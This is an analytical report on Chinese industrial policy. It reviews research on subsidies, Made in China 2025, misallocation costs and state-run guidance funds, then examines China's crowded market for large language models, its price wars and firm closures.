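An average could still hide a few enormous winners, and the defence of the state-guided push depends on them. A regression that weights companies equally would count BYD no more than a failing textile mill. Howell's *Picking winners in China* (2017) examined this possibility using firms with sales above 5 million yuan from 2001 to 2007. It found that subsidies reduced performance in both low- and high-technology industries, although they encouraged innovation in the latter. It found no support for the hope that some firms would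 later bring society benefits large enough to justify lower average efficiency. Seven years is a short time for such benefits to appear, however, and BYD only began making cars during that period.

Subsidies can also hurt the firms that don't get them. *The Challenges of Chinese Industrial Policy*, by Branstetter and Li, reviews a study by Du and colleagues (2023) that used data on industrial firms from 1998 to 2007. Subsidised firms became more productive, but unsubsidised firms in the same local cluster became less so, and the losses tended to outweigh the gains. A study that looks only at recipients would miss those losses. In solar, by contrast, patents rose in cities next to the subsidising ones.

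### Made in China 2025

In May 2015 Beijing announced Made in China 2025, a plan to move the country's factories from cheap goods to advanced ones. It named ten industries, including robots, aircraft, electric cars and medical equipment, and aimed to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. The government never published a list of the companies it supported.

Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, therefore searched companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2018 for the name of the plan. A manual check showed that companies mentioning the plan expected to benefit from it. Using data from 2011 to 2018, they compared 718 manufacturers that mentioned it with 939 that didn't, before and after each company's first mention. The table gives their estimates, with 95% ranges calculated from the standard errors.

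| Outcome | Estimated effect of the plan | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation subsidies | +20% | +4% to +38% |
| Total subsidies | −10% | −23% to +7% |
| Research spending as a share of sales | +0.5 percentage points | +0.1 to +0.8 |
| Total factor productivity | +1.1% | −2.4% to +4.7% |
| Sales per worker | −2.6% | −6.1% to +1.0% |

The supported companies spent more on research, but the study found no clear gain in productivity, profit margins or patents. Extending the data to 2021 gave similar results. The patent result is the least reliable, because officials chose companies partly on their patents, and these companies' patents were already growing faster than others' before the plan. SCCEI adds that the supported companies had also been more productive and received more subsidies.

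The range for productivity includes a gain of 4%, which would be valuable, so these results can't show that the plan failed. They are also weak evidence about subsidies in general. Companies that mentioned the plan got no more money in total than the others, so the comparison tests the effect of the plan's label and a shift toward innovation grants.

The plan did better at making China less dependent on imports. According to Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful*, slides the US Chamber of Commerce published, Beijing achieved much of this by pressing foreign companies to move high-tech production and research to China if they wanted to keep selling there. This improved China's industrial position, but competition among Chinese start-ups contributed little to it.

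### Spreading support among competitors

The best statistical evidence for the defenders comes from an earlier period. *Industrial Policy and Competition* (Aghion, Cai and colleagues, 2015) covers China's medium and large manufacturers from 1998 to 2007, excluding foreign-owned and majority state-owned firms. Its main regressions use between 750,000 and 960,000 yearly observations of firms.

In the theory of Aghion and colleagues, two strong firms would rather make different products than compete. If a policy draws both into the same industry, each has to cut its costs to get ahead of the other, and productivity grows. They expect this benefit only if the support is open to both firms, since a subsidy for just one would leave the other free to stay out of the industry. Hausmann and Rodrik gave nearly the opposite advice, that public money should pay for variety.

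To test this, they measured how evenly each kind of support was spread among the firms in a city's industry:

evenness = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one firm's share of the support. If ten firms get 10% each, the evenness is 0.9. If one firm gets 70% and three others get 10% each, it is 0.48. The figure for each firm excludes that firm's own support, to keep a city's habit of favouring its best firms from distorting the result.

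Moving from 0 (one firm gets everything) to 1 (perfectly even) was associated with productivity 3.9% higher for subsidies, 8.6–10.3% higher for tax breaks and 5.7–8.5% higher for cheap loans. Moving from 0.48 to 0.9 covers less than half that range, so for subsidies it corresponds to about 1.6% higher productivity. The effect of spreading subsidies roughly tripled when the researchers gave more weight to young firms, but did not grow when they gave more weight to large ones.

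Aghion and colleagues also found that firms receiving subsidies were about 1% more productive, while Howell found harm in overlapping years and Branstetter and colleagues found harm in later years. The samples and methods differ, so it remains uncertain whether the average effect is positive or negative. The finding about spreading support is more robust because it held for subsidies, tax breaks and loans, and under two ways of calculating productivity.

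The study is still not evidence for paying hundreds of firms to enter an industry. Its data cover firms that had already reached a certain size, and the gain comes from making them compete on equal terms. It also doesn't subtract the cost of the support. In shipbuilding, the subsidies that created new yards did worst. Chinese officials at the time were not pairing subsidies with competition, since the correlation between the two across cities and industries was only 0.03.

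Competition raised productivity only up to a point. Estimated productivity peaked where profits, after subtracting the cost of capital, were roughly 7–14% of sales, and fiercer competition beyond that point went with lower productivity. In 2026 large industrial firms earned less than that even before subtracting the cost of capital, and carmakers earned less still. The estimate comes from a curve fitted to data that are two decades old, so it can't settle whether involution has gone too far, but it is evidence against the idea that more competition is always better.

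### What misallocation costs the whole economy

Even if every subsidised firm became more productive, the country could lose output by moving workers and capital to where they add less. Suppose the last worker hired at an unsubsidised factory adds 200,000 yuan of output a year, while a subsidised factory keeps hiring until its last worker adds only 150,000. Moving one worker from the subsidised factory to the unsubsidised one would raise total output by 50,000 yuan a year without any extra workers or capital.

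Economists look for such gaps in revenue productivity, the sales a firm gets from a given bundle of workers and capital. If nothing distorted the market, it would be about the same at every firm in an industry. Chen, Herrera and Lugauer (2022), in *Policy and Misallocation*, found that it became more uneven in Chinese industries that the government had targeted than in the others, which suggests that the policies lowered productivity overall. In the standard model, the cost is:

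loss in total factor productivity ≈ (σ ÷ 2) × variance of log revenue productivity

Here σ measures how easily buyers switch from one firm's product to another's. Because the variance depends on squared differences, doubling the gaps quadruples the loss. A few very generous subsidies can therefore do more damage than many small ones.

*Industrial Policy in China* (2025), an IMF working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, uses the accounts of listed companies and the land registry to estimate the national cost of the main kinds of support. Cash subsidies came to about 2% of GDP a year, tax breaks to 1.5%, and cheap land and cheap credit to roughly half a percent each. The total of more than 4% is at least twice the figure that Dan Wang and Kroeber gave. It is also about twenty times the cash that listed companies reported in 2018, so the company studies capture only a small part of the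 support.

They then used a model of the economy to estimate how much this support, together with trade and regulatory barriers, distorts the use of workers and capital. They estimated that these distortions lower total factor productivity by about 1.2% and GDP by up to 2%. GDP falls by more because lower productivity also makes investment less worthwhile. In a standard growth model where capital earns 40% of income, a 1.2% fall in productivity eventually lowers GDP by 1.2 ÷ 0.6, or 2%.

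In the formula above, if σ is 3, a 1.2% loss requires policy to create differences in revenue productivity with a standard deviation of only about 9%. That is a modest distortion, so the estimate is not extreme. It describes the level of output, not its growth rate, so each year's output is up to 2% lower than it would otherwise be for as long as the policy continues. The 4% should not be added to this loss, because most of that money moves from taxpayers and savers to companies.

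The method compares firms as they are now, so a start-up that builds a factory two years before it sells anything looks like misallocated capital, whether it later succeeds like Li Auto or fails like Sailin. The estimate also leaves out learning by doing and spillovers like those in solar, which are the reasons economists usually give for industrial policy.

The IMF figure therefore implies that spillovers, future gains and national security together need to be worth up to 2% of GDP a year to justify the whole programme. One successful industry is unlikely to provide that much alone, and Fang and colleagues found that productivity gains across targeted industries were short-lived. Wu, Zhu and Groenewold (2019), also covered in Branstetter and Li's review, studied 419 industries from 1999 to 2010 and found that an industry's output rose when a provincial five-year plan named it, but that the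 effect disappeared when the plan ended.

### Do the new industries still need subsidies?

On June 1, 2026, the OECD published a report on its MAGIC database, which tracks subsidies to large manufacturers around the world. The OECD concluded that Chinese firms receive far larger subsidies than firms elsewhere, and that the money is concentrated in industries such as solar panels, semiconductors and wind power.

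Zhu He and Guo Kai of the China Finance 40 Forum (CF40), a Chinese think tank, replied within two weeks. *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated* (Jia, 2026) presents their study in English. They used the 2018–2025 annual reports of more than 5,300 non-financial listed companies and divided the companies into a "new economy" and an "old economy". The new economy includes electric cars, batteries, solar panels, computing and semiconductors.

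Zhu and Guo reasoned that if cheap state credit were behind the new industries, it would show up in company finances. But new-economy companies had less debt than other companies, borrowed for shorter periods, covered more of their investment from their own earnings and raised most of their outside money by selling shares. Government subsidies peaked in 2022, and about two-thirds went to the old economy. Zhu and Guo accept that some companies relied heavily on subsidies in their early years, but they object that the OECD drew a sweeping conclusion from a small sample.

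Some of this result follows from the method, because Zhu and Guo sorted companies partly by profitability, and profitable companies have more earnings to invest. Companies that sell shares may still receive state support, because government guidance funds buy shares. Whether the new economy's third of the subsidies is large depends on its size relative to the old economy.

The OECD compares Chinese manufacturers with foreign ones, while CF40 compares Chinese companies with one another. Chinese solar firms can receive more in subsidies than German ones and less than Chinese builders and railways. Timing also matters, because subsidies can start an industry and then become unnecessary, as they are supposed to in a successful push.

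Zhu and Guo go further, saying that subsidies mostly did not create the new industries. Their data are poorly suited to that claim, since they begin in 2018 and cover only companies that lasted long enough to list. Hefei, for example, rescued NIO while its shares traded in New York. If Zhu and Guo are right anyway, their argument weakens the case of the push's defenders more than the OECD's, because the state would then have paid for companies that would have succeeded without its help.

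### How losing firms stay open

In the invented example of 100 firms, the push stopped paying off if the losing firms survived on public support for more than about 2.6 years. Branstetter and Li describe a pattern that makes such quick exits unlikely. Chinese industrial policy tends to draw so many firms into an industry that the government itself later judges the number excessive. Factories then run below capacity, and consolidation takes longer than the government wants.

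These statistics don't measure how long a typical loss-making firm lasts, and such a figure would be hard to produce. Most Chinese companies are unlisted and don't have to disclose their subsidies, so outsiders can't easily tell which ones survive on public money. The best-documented cases are still shipyards and carmakers, and firms in both industries have been slow to close.

Local governments delay closures because they want their region to take part in each national priority, and because closures put people out of work. Branstetter and colleagues found that when a listed company's subsidies doubled, it employed about 0.3% more people that year, but most of the increase disappeared the next year. This small effect is weak evidence that subsidies protect jobs, and SCCEI's *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?* suggests that companies may be adjusting their headcount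 to qualify for subsidies. The economist Nicholas Lardy calculated that state-owned companies, which face the most pressure to protect jobs, received 70% of all subsidies to listed firms in 2015.

The Chinese government sometimes orders companies to close capacity. In August 2010 the industry ministry published a list of 2,087 companies in 18 industries and gave them until the end of September to shut down outdated capacity. Such orders are faster than waiting for bankruptcies, but they often affect firms regardless of whether their costs are high. In recent years they have increasingly favoured state-owned companies, which are usually less productive than their private competitors. Some companies evade the orders, and local governments protect others. Many firms can therefore close while many less productive ones survive.

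## Venture capital run by the state: deal records and a field experiment

Company accounts list the subsidies a firm received, but much of the money behind China's AI companies comes from the state buying shares in them. Records of those purchases show which firms the state chose and who invested after it, though they cover the start of a firm's life far better than its end.

### How the money travels

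In a venture fund, investors called limited partners supply the money, and a general partner chooses the companies and manages the investments. Government guidance funds work similarly. A ministry or city contributes part of the capital and expects banks, state-owned companies and private investors to add the rest. When a guidance fund invests through other funds, the managers of those funds choose the companies.

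The national venture capital guidance fund, which began in December 2025, has three tiers. The central government put 100 billion yuan into the top tier. The second tier consists of three regional funds for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong, which plan to invest in more than 600 sub-funds, the third tier. China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) puts each regional fund at over 50 billion yuan, while Leia Wang gives their registered capital as 30 to 47 billion. Sub-funds must put at least 70% of their money into seed-stage and early-stage companies, and their average size can't exceed 1 billion yuan, according to *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* (Ouyang, 2025). No regional fund may be a sub-fund's largest investor, so every sub-fund manager must find another investor to contribute more.

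Caixin Global (2025) reported that the fund favours firms valued at under 500 million yuan and limits each investment to 50 million yuan. If 600 sub-funds had 1 billion yuan each, they would have to make at least 12,000 investments to spend it all, although several might invest in the same firm. Few venture programmes have planned for entry on that scale.

The other new fund is for AI alone. The industry and finance ministries set it up with 60 billion yuan (Ma and Tan, 2025, *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation*). It has a 13-year horizon, and its only limited partner is the third round of the national chip fund, according to Zhang (2025). Adding the AI fund to the chip fund's 344 billion yuan therefore counts the same money twice.

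In one selection round, 53 organisations applied to Shanghai's three main industry funds, which chose 17 sub-funds, six of them for AI, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). The city funds plan to invest 4.71 billion yuan in sub-funds with a combined size of 22.89 billion, so other investors would contribute almost four yuan for each yuan from the city funds. Those investors need not be private. National auditors found in 2016 that private capital made up only 15% of the money raised by a sample of 235 guidance funds, according to Wei, Ang and Jia's *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*.

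### Promised money and spent money

By the end of 2024, China's 2,178 guidance funds had 7.7 trillion yuan in committed capital, according to Leia Wang's figures from the data company Zero2IPO. Without infrastructure funds, the total was 6.44 trillion, against a target of 10.39 trillion. Committed capital is money that investors have promised, some of which they never pay in.

Wei and colleagues found that of the 1,849 guidance funds that existed by 2021, only 26% had reached their target size and only 34% had made even one investment. Interviewees in Beijing told them that local leaders like to announce big targets but then hold back, because a loss could get them accused of mismanaging state assets. The trillions that both admirers and critics of the policy quote are therefore a poor guide to what the state has spent.

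### Which AI firms got state money

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of state investment in AI. It combines two commercial databases of venture deals with China's company register, which records shareholders. Because 73% of the money passed through intermediate funds, the researchers traced each stake through up to four layers of ownership, until they could link more than 90% of the money to companies that make products or sell services. The data cover 1,863 government funds, 6,514 intermediate funds and 45,419 companies.

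The paper's headline figure is $912 billion over the decade to mid-2023. The paper uses it in one place for the amount invested and in another for the funds' total capital, so it may include money that hadn't yet reached a company. Zero2IPO counted a similar amount, $895 billion in commitments, a year and a half later.

Beraja and colleagues identified AI firms by searching registered business descriptions for terms such as "machine learning", "big data" and "automation". They found 1.4 million firms, of which 9,623 had received government venture money, $184 billion in all. By this loose definition, the 80,000 AI companies that reportedly closed within two years would be only about 6% of the total. The state invested in fewer than 1% of the firms, so guidance funds don't explain why most of them entered AI. Some will have received cheap land or grants, which these records don't show.

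Government and private funds invested in similar industries. AI firms received 23% of the money from government funds and 21% from private ones, and four of the top five industries by investment were the same for both. This makes it harder to argue that the state funded a technology that private investors were neglecting.

They differed more in where they invested. Private funds cluster in rich coastal provinces, and some poorer provinces have almost none. Government funds are spread roughly in line with AI firms, though poorer provinces have somewhat more than their share. Since China restricts where people can settle, a talented founder inland may never meet a private investor in Shanghai, but a local government fund can invest instead. The same pattern would appear, however, if every provincial government wanted an AI industry, including those with little chance of building one.

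### Weaker firms that grew faster

Beraja and colleagues measured firms by the number of software products they had made. At the time of investment, private-backed firms had made about three times as many products as government-backed firms. Government-backed firms then increased their output by around 500% by the end of 2023, faster than private-backed firms did, but private-backed firms still produced more in total.

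Some of that difference in growth rates could come from the government-backed firms' low starting point. Suppose a government-backed firm goes from 2 programs to 12, and a private-backed one from 6 to 30. The first grows by 500% and adds 10 programs, while the second grows by 400% but adds 24.

The bigger problem is working out how much of the firms' growth the investment caused. The researchers compared firms of similar age, location and earlier output, but a fund may know things about a firm that aren't in any database. Firms backed by a fund from their own region looked no better beforehand than firms backed from elsewhere, yet they produced more software by 2023. Beraja and colleagues take this as a sign that local funds are good at spotting promising firms. If so, some of the growth would have happened without the investment. Government-backed firms may also win public contracts more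 easily, and many of them had private investors too.

The study also can't show that the growth was worth its cost. The government funds put an average of about $19 million into each AI firm, and a count of programs can't be compared with that sum because it gives a trivial tool the same weight as a successful product. Beraja and colleagues say more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the investment.

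### Do private investors follow the state?

Of the 9,623 AI firms with government money, 4,115 also had private venture investors. The government invested first in 71% of those cases, compared with about half if the order were random.

Private investors were more likely to put money into a firm after a government fund had bought into it directly than after government money had reached it through an intermediate fund. The difference was larger for firms with weak records. Private investors therefore seem to respond to the government's choice of firm. They may think that officials have spotted a good firm, or they may expect a firm with state shareholders to get licences and contracts. In the second case, they are investing because of political protection, and their investment is weak evidence of the firm's quality. Beraja and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart.

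The 71% also leaves out the 5,508 firms (57% of the total) that had government money but no private venture investment. Some were probably too young to have attracted any. Policymakers who rely on private investors to finish what the state began need to know what happened to the rest.

### Why cities swapped subsidies for shares

Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026), in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, trace the growth of state venture investing to a 2014 change in the law that limited local borrowing and brought all local spending into the budget. Beijing also barred local governments from setting their own subsidy rates. Officials still needed economic growth to win promotion, so they turned to buying shares in companies, which the central government allowed and which brought in outside money. The government's share of all venture deals reached about 40% by the early 2020s.

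The reform required more change from cities that had relied heavily on subsidies in 2011–2013 than from those that hadn't. Cheng and colleagues compared the two groups from 2009 to 2021 and found that they had followed parallel trends before the reform. Afterwards, each 1% of extra subsidy in the earlier period was associated with 0.38% more government venture deals and 0.35% more private ones. That means about 30% more government deals and 27% more private ones for a city that had subsidised twice as heavily as another.

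Such a city also had about 5% fewer new firms after the reform. The new firms had more registered capital (money pledged by their owners), which Cheng and colleagues read as a sign of quality. They think that funds are pickier than subsidy offices and discourage weak entrants. This fits the shipbuilding result, where entry subsidies drew in high-cost yards, and suggests that state equity supports new firms better than a general subsidy does.

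The evidence that screening improved is weaker than the evidence for the switch from subsidies to share purchases. The reform cut subsidies and encouraged share purchases at the same time, so entry may have fallen only because subsidies shrank. Registered capital measures how much owners promise to put in, so a bad company with rich owners can have plenty of it. Patents granted rose more in the affected cities, but that result disappeared when the researchers allowed each province its own trend. The result for patent citations held up better. The number and quality of firms that closed didn't change noticeably, so the new method didn't visibly speed up the exit of weak firms.

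Cheng and colleagues also found that government funds choose older and better-capitalised firms than private funds do. This is a sensible way to avoid losses, but it weakens the case for state venture capital, which is that the state can fund young, risky firms that private investors won't. The new national fund's 70% rule looks like an attempt to correct this.

### Do good fund managers want state money?

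A guidance fund that works through private managers can only be as good as the managers who will take its money. Deal records don't show which managers refused, so Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023) ran an experiment to find out, reported in *Investing with the Government*.

In 2019 the researchers worked with Zero2IPO, which introduces fund managers to investors. Each of 688 managers rated 20 profiles of hypothetical investors on how much they would like to work with the investor and how likely the investor was to want to work with them. The researchers assigned features such as size, headquarters and government ties at random. When profiles with government ties got lower ratings, the ties themselves had to be the reason, since the other features were the same on average. The managers knew that the profiles were invented, but they had a reason to answer honestly because Zero2IPO promised to use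 their ratings to introduce them to real investors.

On average, managers disliked government investors. SCCEI's *Do China’s Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?* reports that they would give up nearly $70 million in potential investment to avoid one. The dislike came entirely from private managers, and the best performers among them felt it most strongly. Managers with a government shareholder didn't mind. Managers who invested in new technology were more averse than those who invested in industries the state already dominates.

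Managers objected most to investment from central agencies and were neutral or slightly positive about investment from local governments, which can speed up permits and cut taxes. In a follow-up survey in 2021, they named political interference in decisions as the main drawback of government money.

Wei and colleagues heard the same from an executive at a leading venture firm, who said that top firms can raise money elsewhere and don't need the state's, while weaker firms want it but struggle to attract other investors. The state therefore risks ending up with the weaker managers. Colonnelli and colleagues found that government investors put disproportionately more money into managers that the government partly owned. Those managers reported a median return of 23.5% a year, compared with 31.2% for private managers.

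Managers had more choice of investors when the experiment was run. Foreign investors have since withdrawn, and state investors supplied more than 80% of the money committed to new private equity funds by the third quarter of 2024, according to *Balancing Safety, Returns, and Local Economic Benefits* (Yue, 2025). A good manager who would have refused state money in 2019 may now have to accept it. That should give the state better managers to choose from, but it doesn't remove the interference that managers complained about.

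### Short terms, local quotas and buy-back clauses

Local officials soon leave their posts, so they gain little from a fund that pays off in fifteen years. Wei and colleagues found that when a local leader leaves, the successor often neglects the old fund and starts a new one to take credit for. A firm that needs a second round of funding may then have no official interested in helping it.

Local governments also attach reinvestment rules, which require a fund to invest some of its money locally. If a city puts 100 million yuan into a fund of 300 million and requires the manager to invest 1.5 times that amount locally, half the fund must go to local projects, even if few of them are good. The manager can meet the quota by backing weaker local firms or by persuading a good firm from elsewhere to open a branch it doesn't need. Beraja and colleagues' finding that local funds choose well doesn't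 justify the rule, because it covers investments made for all sorts of reasons and doesn't separate out those made only to fill a quota.

In January 2025, China's cabinet told local governments not to set up funds to lure companies and encouraged them to reduce or drop reinvestment rules (*Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council*, 2025). The national fund has no reinvestment requirement, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025), but its regional funds still need local governments as partners.

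A third pressure comes from the contracts. Leia Wang reports that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals include a redemption clause, which makes a company buy back an investor's stake, with interest, if it misses a target, such as listing on a stock exchange by a set date. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. With interest at 8%, an investor who put in 30 million yuan could demand 44 million after five years. Investors have begun to pursue founders' personal assets, and founders who can't pay may end up on a national blacklist of debtors. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court says that investors must use their redemption right within six months, which gives each of them a reason to demand payment before the others do.

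These clauses make shares work much like a loan, so founders bear losses that venture investors normally absorb. Founders who could lose their homes if their firm fails have good reason to copy an existing product rather than try something riskier. They are also less likely to start a second company with what they learned from the first, so the country loses one of the possible benefits of failed firms. Leia Wang's figures cover the whole market, and it isn't clear how often guidance funds require these terms.

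### Many funds, few separate bets

Provinces copy each other's funds as well as each other's plans. An executive at a private equity firm told Wei and colleagues that every province had set up funds for the industries in the Made in China 2025 plan. Almost every province had one for medicine, although only a few cities had strong medical companies.

A standard formula shows how far this reduces the number of separate bets. Suppose the results of any two funds have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together. If the funds are the same size and equally risky, the average result of n funds is as uncertain as that of this many unrelated funds:

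n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between sub-funds' returns were only 0.1, the 600 planned sub-funds would spread risk about as well as 10 unrelated ones, and 60 would spread it about as well as 9. Adding funds barely helps unless they invest in different things. The real correlation is unknown, but it is probably higher among funds that all invest in language models or humanoid robots in the same two years. Private investors who follow the state raise it further.

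Under the 2025 guidelines, a government should not, in principle, have two funds for the same industry. That stops a city from competing with itself, but 31 provinces could still each set up an AI fund. The guidelines rely on the national planning agency to steer local governments away from such duplication, but its earlier warnings haven't had much effect.

### Returns, losses and permission to fail

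No public source gives the realised profits and losses of guidance funds as a whole. Many of the funds date from the boom of 2015 and 2016 and have long lives, so they may still hold shares they can't easily value. The 23.5% annual return that managers reported to Colonnelli and colleagues would double an investment in a little over three years, which is hard to believe for a typical manager unless much of the gain exists only on paper. Wei and colleagues cite a 125% return for the national chip fund by 2019, but they call it one of the most successful funds.

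The known losses are mostly individual cases. IANS's *China tightens oversight of over $3 trillion private fund sector* (2026) reports that in June 2026 local authorities were asking how much public money was tied up in Dreame Technology, a fast-growing technology company. Shenzhen, one of the richest cities, closed 19 inactive sub-funds in 2021 and took back 5.72 billion yuan it had committed. Closing idle funds this way is useful discipline, but poorer places may be less able to do it.

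Official scoring doesn't help much either. Under rules from 2018, half of a guidance fund's score depended on policy goals, such as how much capital it drew into favoured industries, and financial returns counted only when the fund ended. A trial system that began in January 2026 also sets benchmarks for supporting national priorities, according to *Govt funds for investment in reform focus* (Ouyang and Zhang, 2026). A fund can therefore score well by investing in a favoured industry, whatever happens to the companies.

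Since 2025 Beijing has also told local governments to tolerate failure. Under the guidelines, they shouldn't judge a fund by the profit or loss of one project or one year. The guidelines also encourage exemptions from blame for managers who did their checks properly. Separate measures, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, call for judging state venture investors over the whole life of a fund. If most of the value comes from a few winners, this is the right way to judge them, and it should make officials less afraid of backing young firms.

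A fund with a 20-year life also creates a problem of accountability, because it will outlast four or more local leaders, and the one who chose its manager will have left office long before the results arrive. Tolerating a failed investment is different from paying to keep the company open, but an official who wants to avoid an embarrassing closure can describe a rescue as patience.

At the same time, Beijing has tightened control of private fund managers. In June 2026, after the cabinet issued stricter rules, regulators approved no new private equity or venture capital managers for the first time in 12 years (China Money Network, *China’s Venture Ecosystem Faces Transformation Amid Stricter Regulations and State Capital Influence*, 2026). Yue (2026), in *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China’s Venture Ecosystem*, expects the rules to remove weak managers and leave state funds dominant.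 Even foreign investors are now partnering with local government funds, as Yicai Global's *VC Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups* reported in November. These changes leave fewer managers to back companies that officials have overlooked.

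## AI models: many entrants, few survivors

Investment records show which AI firms received state money, but not whether the best ones needed it. The market for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a good case to study. Many companies entered it after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and enough is public about the few leaders to see who funded them.

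### The war of a hundred models

In September 2023 a Tencent executive described the market as a "war of a hundred models." China then had at least 130 large language models, 40% of the world total, according to a count by the brokerage CLSA (The Japan Times, 2023). Leia Wang also gives a figure of 130. By July 2025 China had 1,509 models, more than 40% of the world total, according to KrASIA's *China leads in global AI model count* (2025).

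Most of these models were adapted from existing ones rather than developed from scratch. Companies must register public generative AI tools with China's internet regulator, which publishes the list. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* found 3,739 tools on it in April 2025, and 971 of them had "large model" in their records. Trivium expects most of the 971 were lightly adjusted copies of a few open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Adjusting an existing model costs a tiny fraction of training a new one.

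The leading developers differed more from one another. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, studied the same register up to November 2025 and found that Alibaba's tools leaned toward online shopping and Tencent's toward entertainment, while DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrated on general models for text. So the other entrants mostly copied, but the few companies that could have produced a winner made somewhat different bets.

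### Prices fell, then split

The price war began in May 2024, when ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offered businesses its Doubao model at 0.8 yuan per million tokens (pieces of words), or about 750,000 English words. ByteDance claimed this was 99% below the industry average (Fortune, 2024). Six days later Alibaba cut the price of one model from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan, and within hours Baidu made two of its smaller models free, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*.

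Leia Wang's statement that prices fell by more than 90% is therefore accurate for the biggest cuts, but these were list prices for selected models. The cuts also hurt start-ups that sell only a model more than they hurt Alibaba and Baidu, which rent out servers and may still charge for computing when a customer comes for a free model.

DeepSeek started another round of the price war in May 2026 by permanently cutting the price of its V4 model by 75%. By the end of June it had added a surcharge for busy hours, as Jiang (2026) reported in *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*. In August it announced large price increases. According to Wallstreetcn, Morgan Stanley calculated that the average price charged by eight leading Chinese developers rose from 12.2 yuan per million tokens of output in early 2025 to 21.9 yuan in mid-2026. The newest models are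 much larger, so part of the rise reflects a better product.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) reports that prices for the cheapest models kept falling, with some cuts reaching 99% in the six months to November. Morgan Stanley's explanation is that a strong developer can easily offer a cheap, small model, but a middling one can't easily build a strong model. If so, AI companies can escape the price war by building better models, a route carmakers have found much harder.

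### Where the 80,000 failures came from

The figure of 80,000 failed AI companies, which commentators often cite as proof of a bubble, goes back to Sun's *Nearly 80,000 Chinese AI-related Firms Disappear Since ChatGPT Launch* (2024), published that August by the Chinese outlet TMTPost. TrendForce (2024) gives the exact count as 78,612. It covers companies that registered between November 30, 2022 and July 29, 2024 and had deregistered or had an "abnormal" status by the end of that period. A Chinese company can get that status just by failing to file its annual report. Leia Wang (2026) placed the closures in "the past two years", but they were older than that.

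The count covers "AI-related" companies, of which 1.8 million were operating in August 2024. The industry ministry counted just over 4,500 companies in the AI industry at the time. Neither article explains what made a company AI-related, but TMTPost had earlier published a similar count of chip companies. *Over 10,000 Chinese Chip Companies Closed in YTD* (2023) included any company with the word "chip" in its name, product names or registered scope of business. Under a similar rule, a shop that listed AI software among the things it might sell would count as AI-related.

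| Count | Companies |
|---|---|
| "AI-related" companies operating, August 2024 | 1,804,000 |
| New "AI-related" companies, November 2022 to July 2024 | 878,000 |
| Of the new companies, deregistered or "abnormal" | 78,612 |
| AI companies on the industry ministry's count, 2024 | Over 4,500 |
| Companies offering the public a generative AI tool, April 2025 | About 2,000 |
| Of those, companies selling such tools to other businesses | About 650 |

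No public source records how many of the 78,612 built anything, but the register of AI tools allows a rough estimate. It lists 2,000 companies, equivalent to about 0.2% of the new registrations. If the failed companies had built tools at that rate, about 180 would have built one. That is probably too high, since many of the 2,000, such as Alibaba, existed long before 2022, but the register also leaves out internal tools and other kinds of AI, which could make the estimate too low.

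The failure rate wasn't high either. The new companies were about ten months old on average, so 9% of them closing implies a rate of roughly 11% a year. Sun quotes an estimate that small and medium-sized Chinese companies last three to five years, which would mean 20–33% close each year. The true rate for AI companies could be higher than 11%, because some owners abandon a company without deregistering it. Even so, the 80,000 closures are weak evidence of a collapse. In the first half of 2026, 55,000 generative AI companies registered, 28% more than a year earlier, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026).

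The start-ups that tried to train leading general models are a more useful sample. Chinese media called the best-funded six the "little tigers": Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. By early 2025, 01.AI had switched to helping companies use AI, mainly DeepSeek's models. Baichuan, whose chief executive had predicted in 2024 that only a handful of major players would survive, turned to medicine. The other four still develop general models. DeepSeek, which was not among the six, became better known than any of them.

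### What the survivors have achieved

Chinese models came close to the best American ones during 2026. Miao cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7% in March. That figure compares scores and doesn't measure how many months behind Chinese companies were. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3 and said that it beat every rival overall except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Axios reported in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that K3 ranked above both in a test of building web pages. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so July's ranking is out of date.

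Foreign developers use Chinese models heavily. Chinese models lead in downloads on Hugging Face and processed more text than American ones in February 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, according to Leia Wang. Neither figure measures the whole market. Automated systems can download the same model many times, and most ChatGPT users don't use OpenRouter.

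American companies have adopted Chinese open-weight models too. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were using them. The models were cheap, effective and easy to customise, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called this a security risk and recommended keeping the models out of federal contracts.

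Popularity abroad brings in less money than one might expect from the download figures. Foreign users get the value of a free model, as they do with the exported robots in the invented example. Moonshot is trying to collect some of that value, and was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about a share of the revenue from hosting K3, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Morgan Stanley also sees Chinese developers tightening their licences so that large users must pay.

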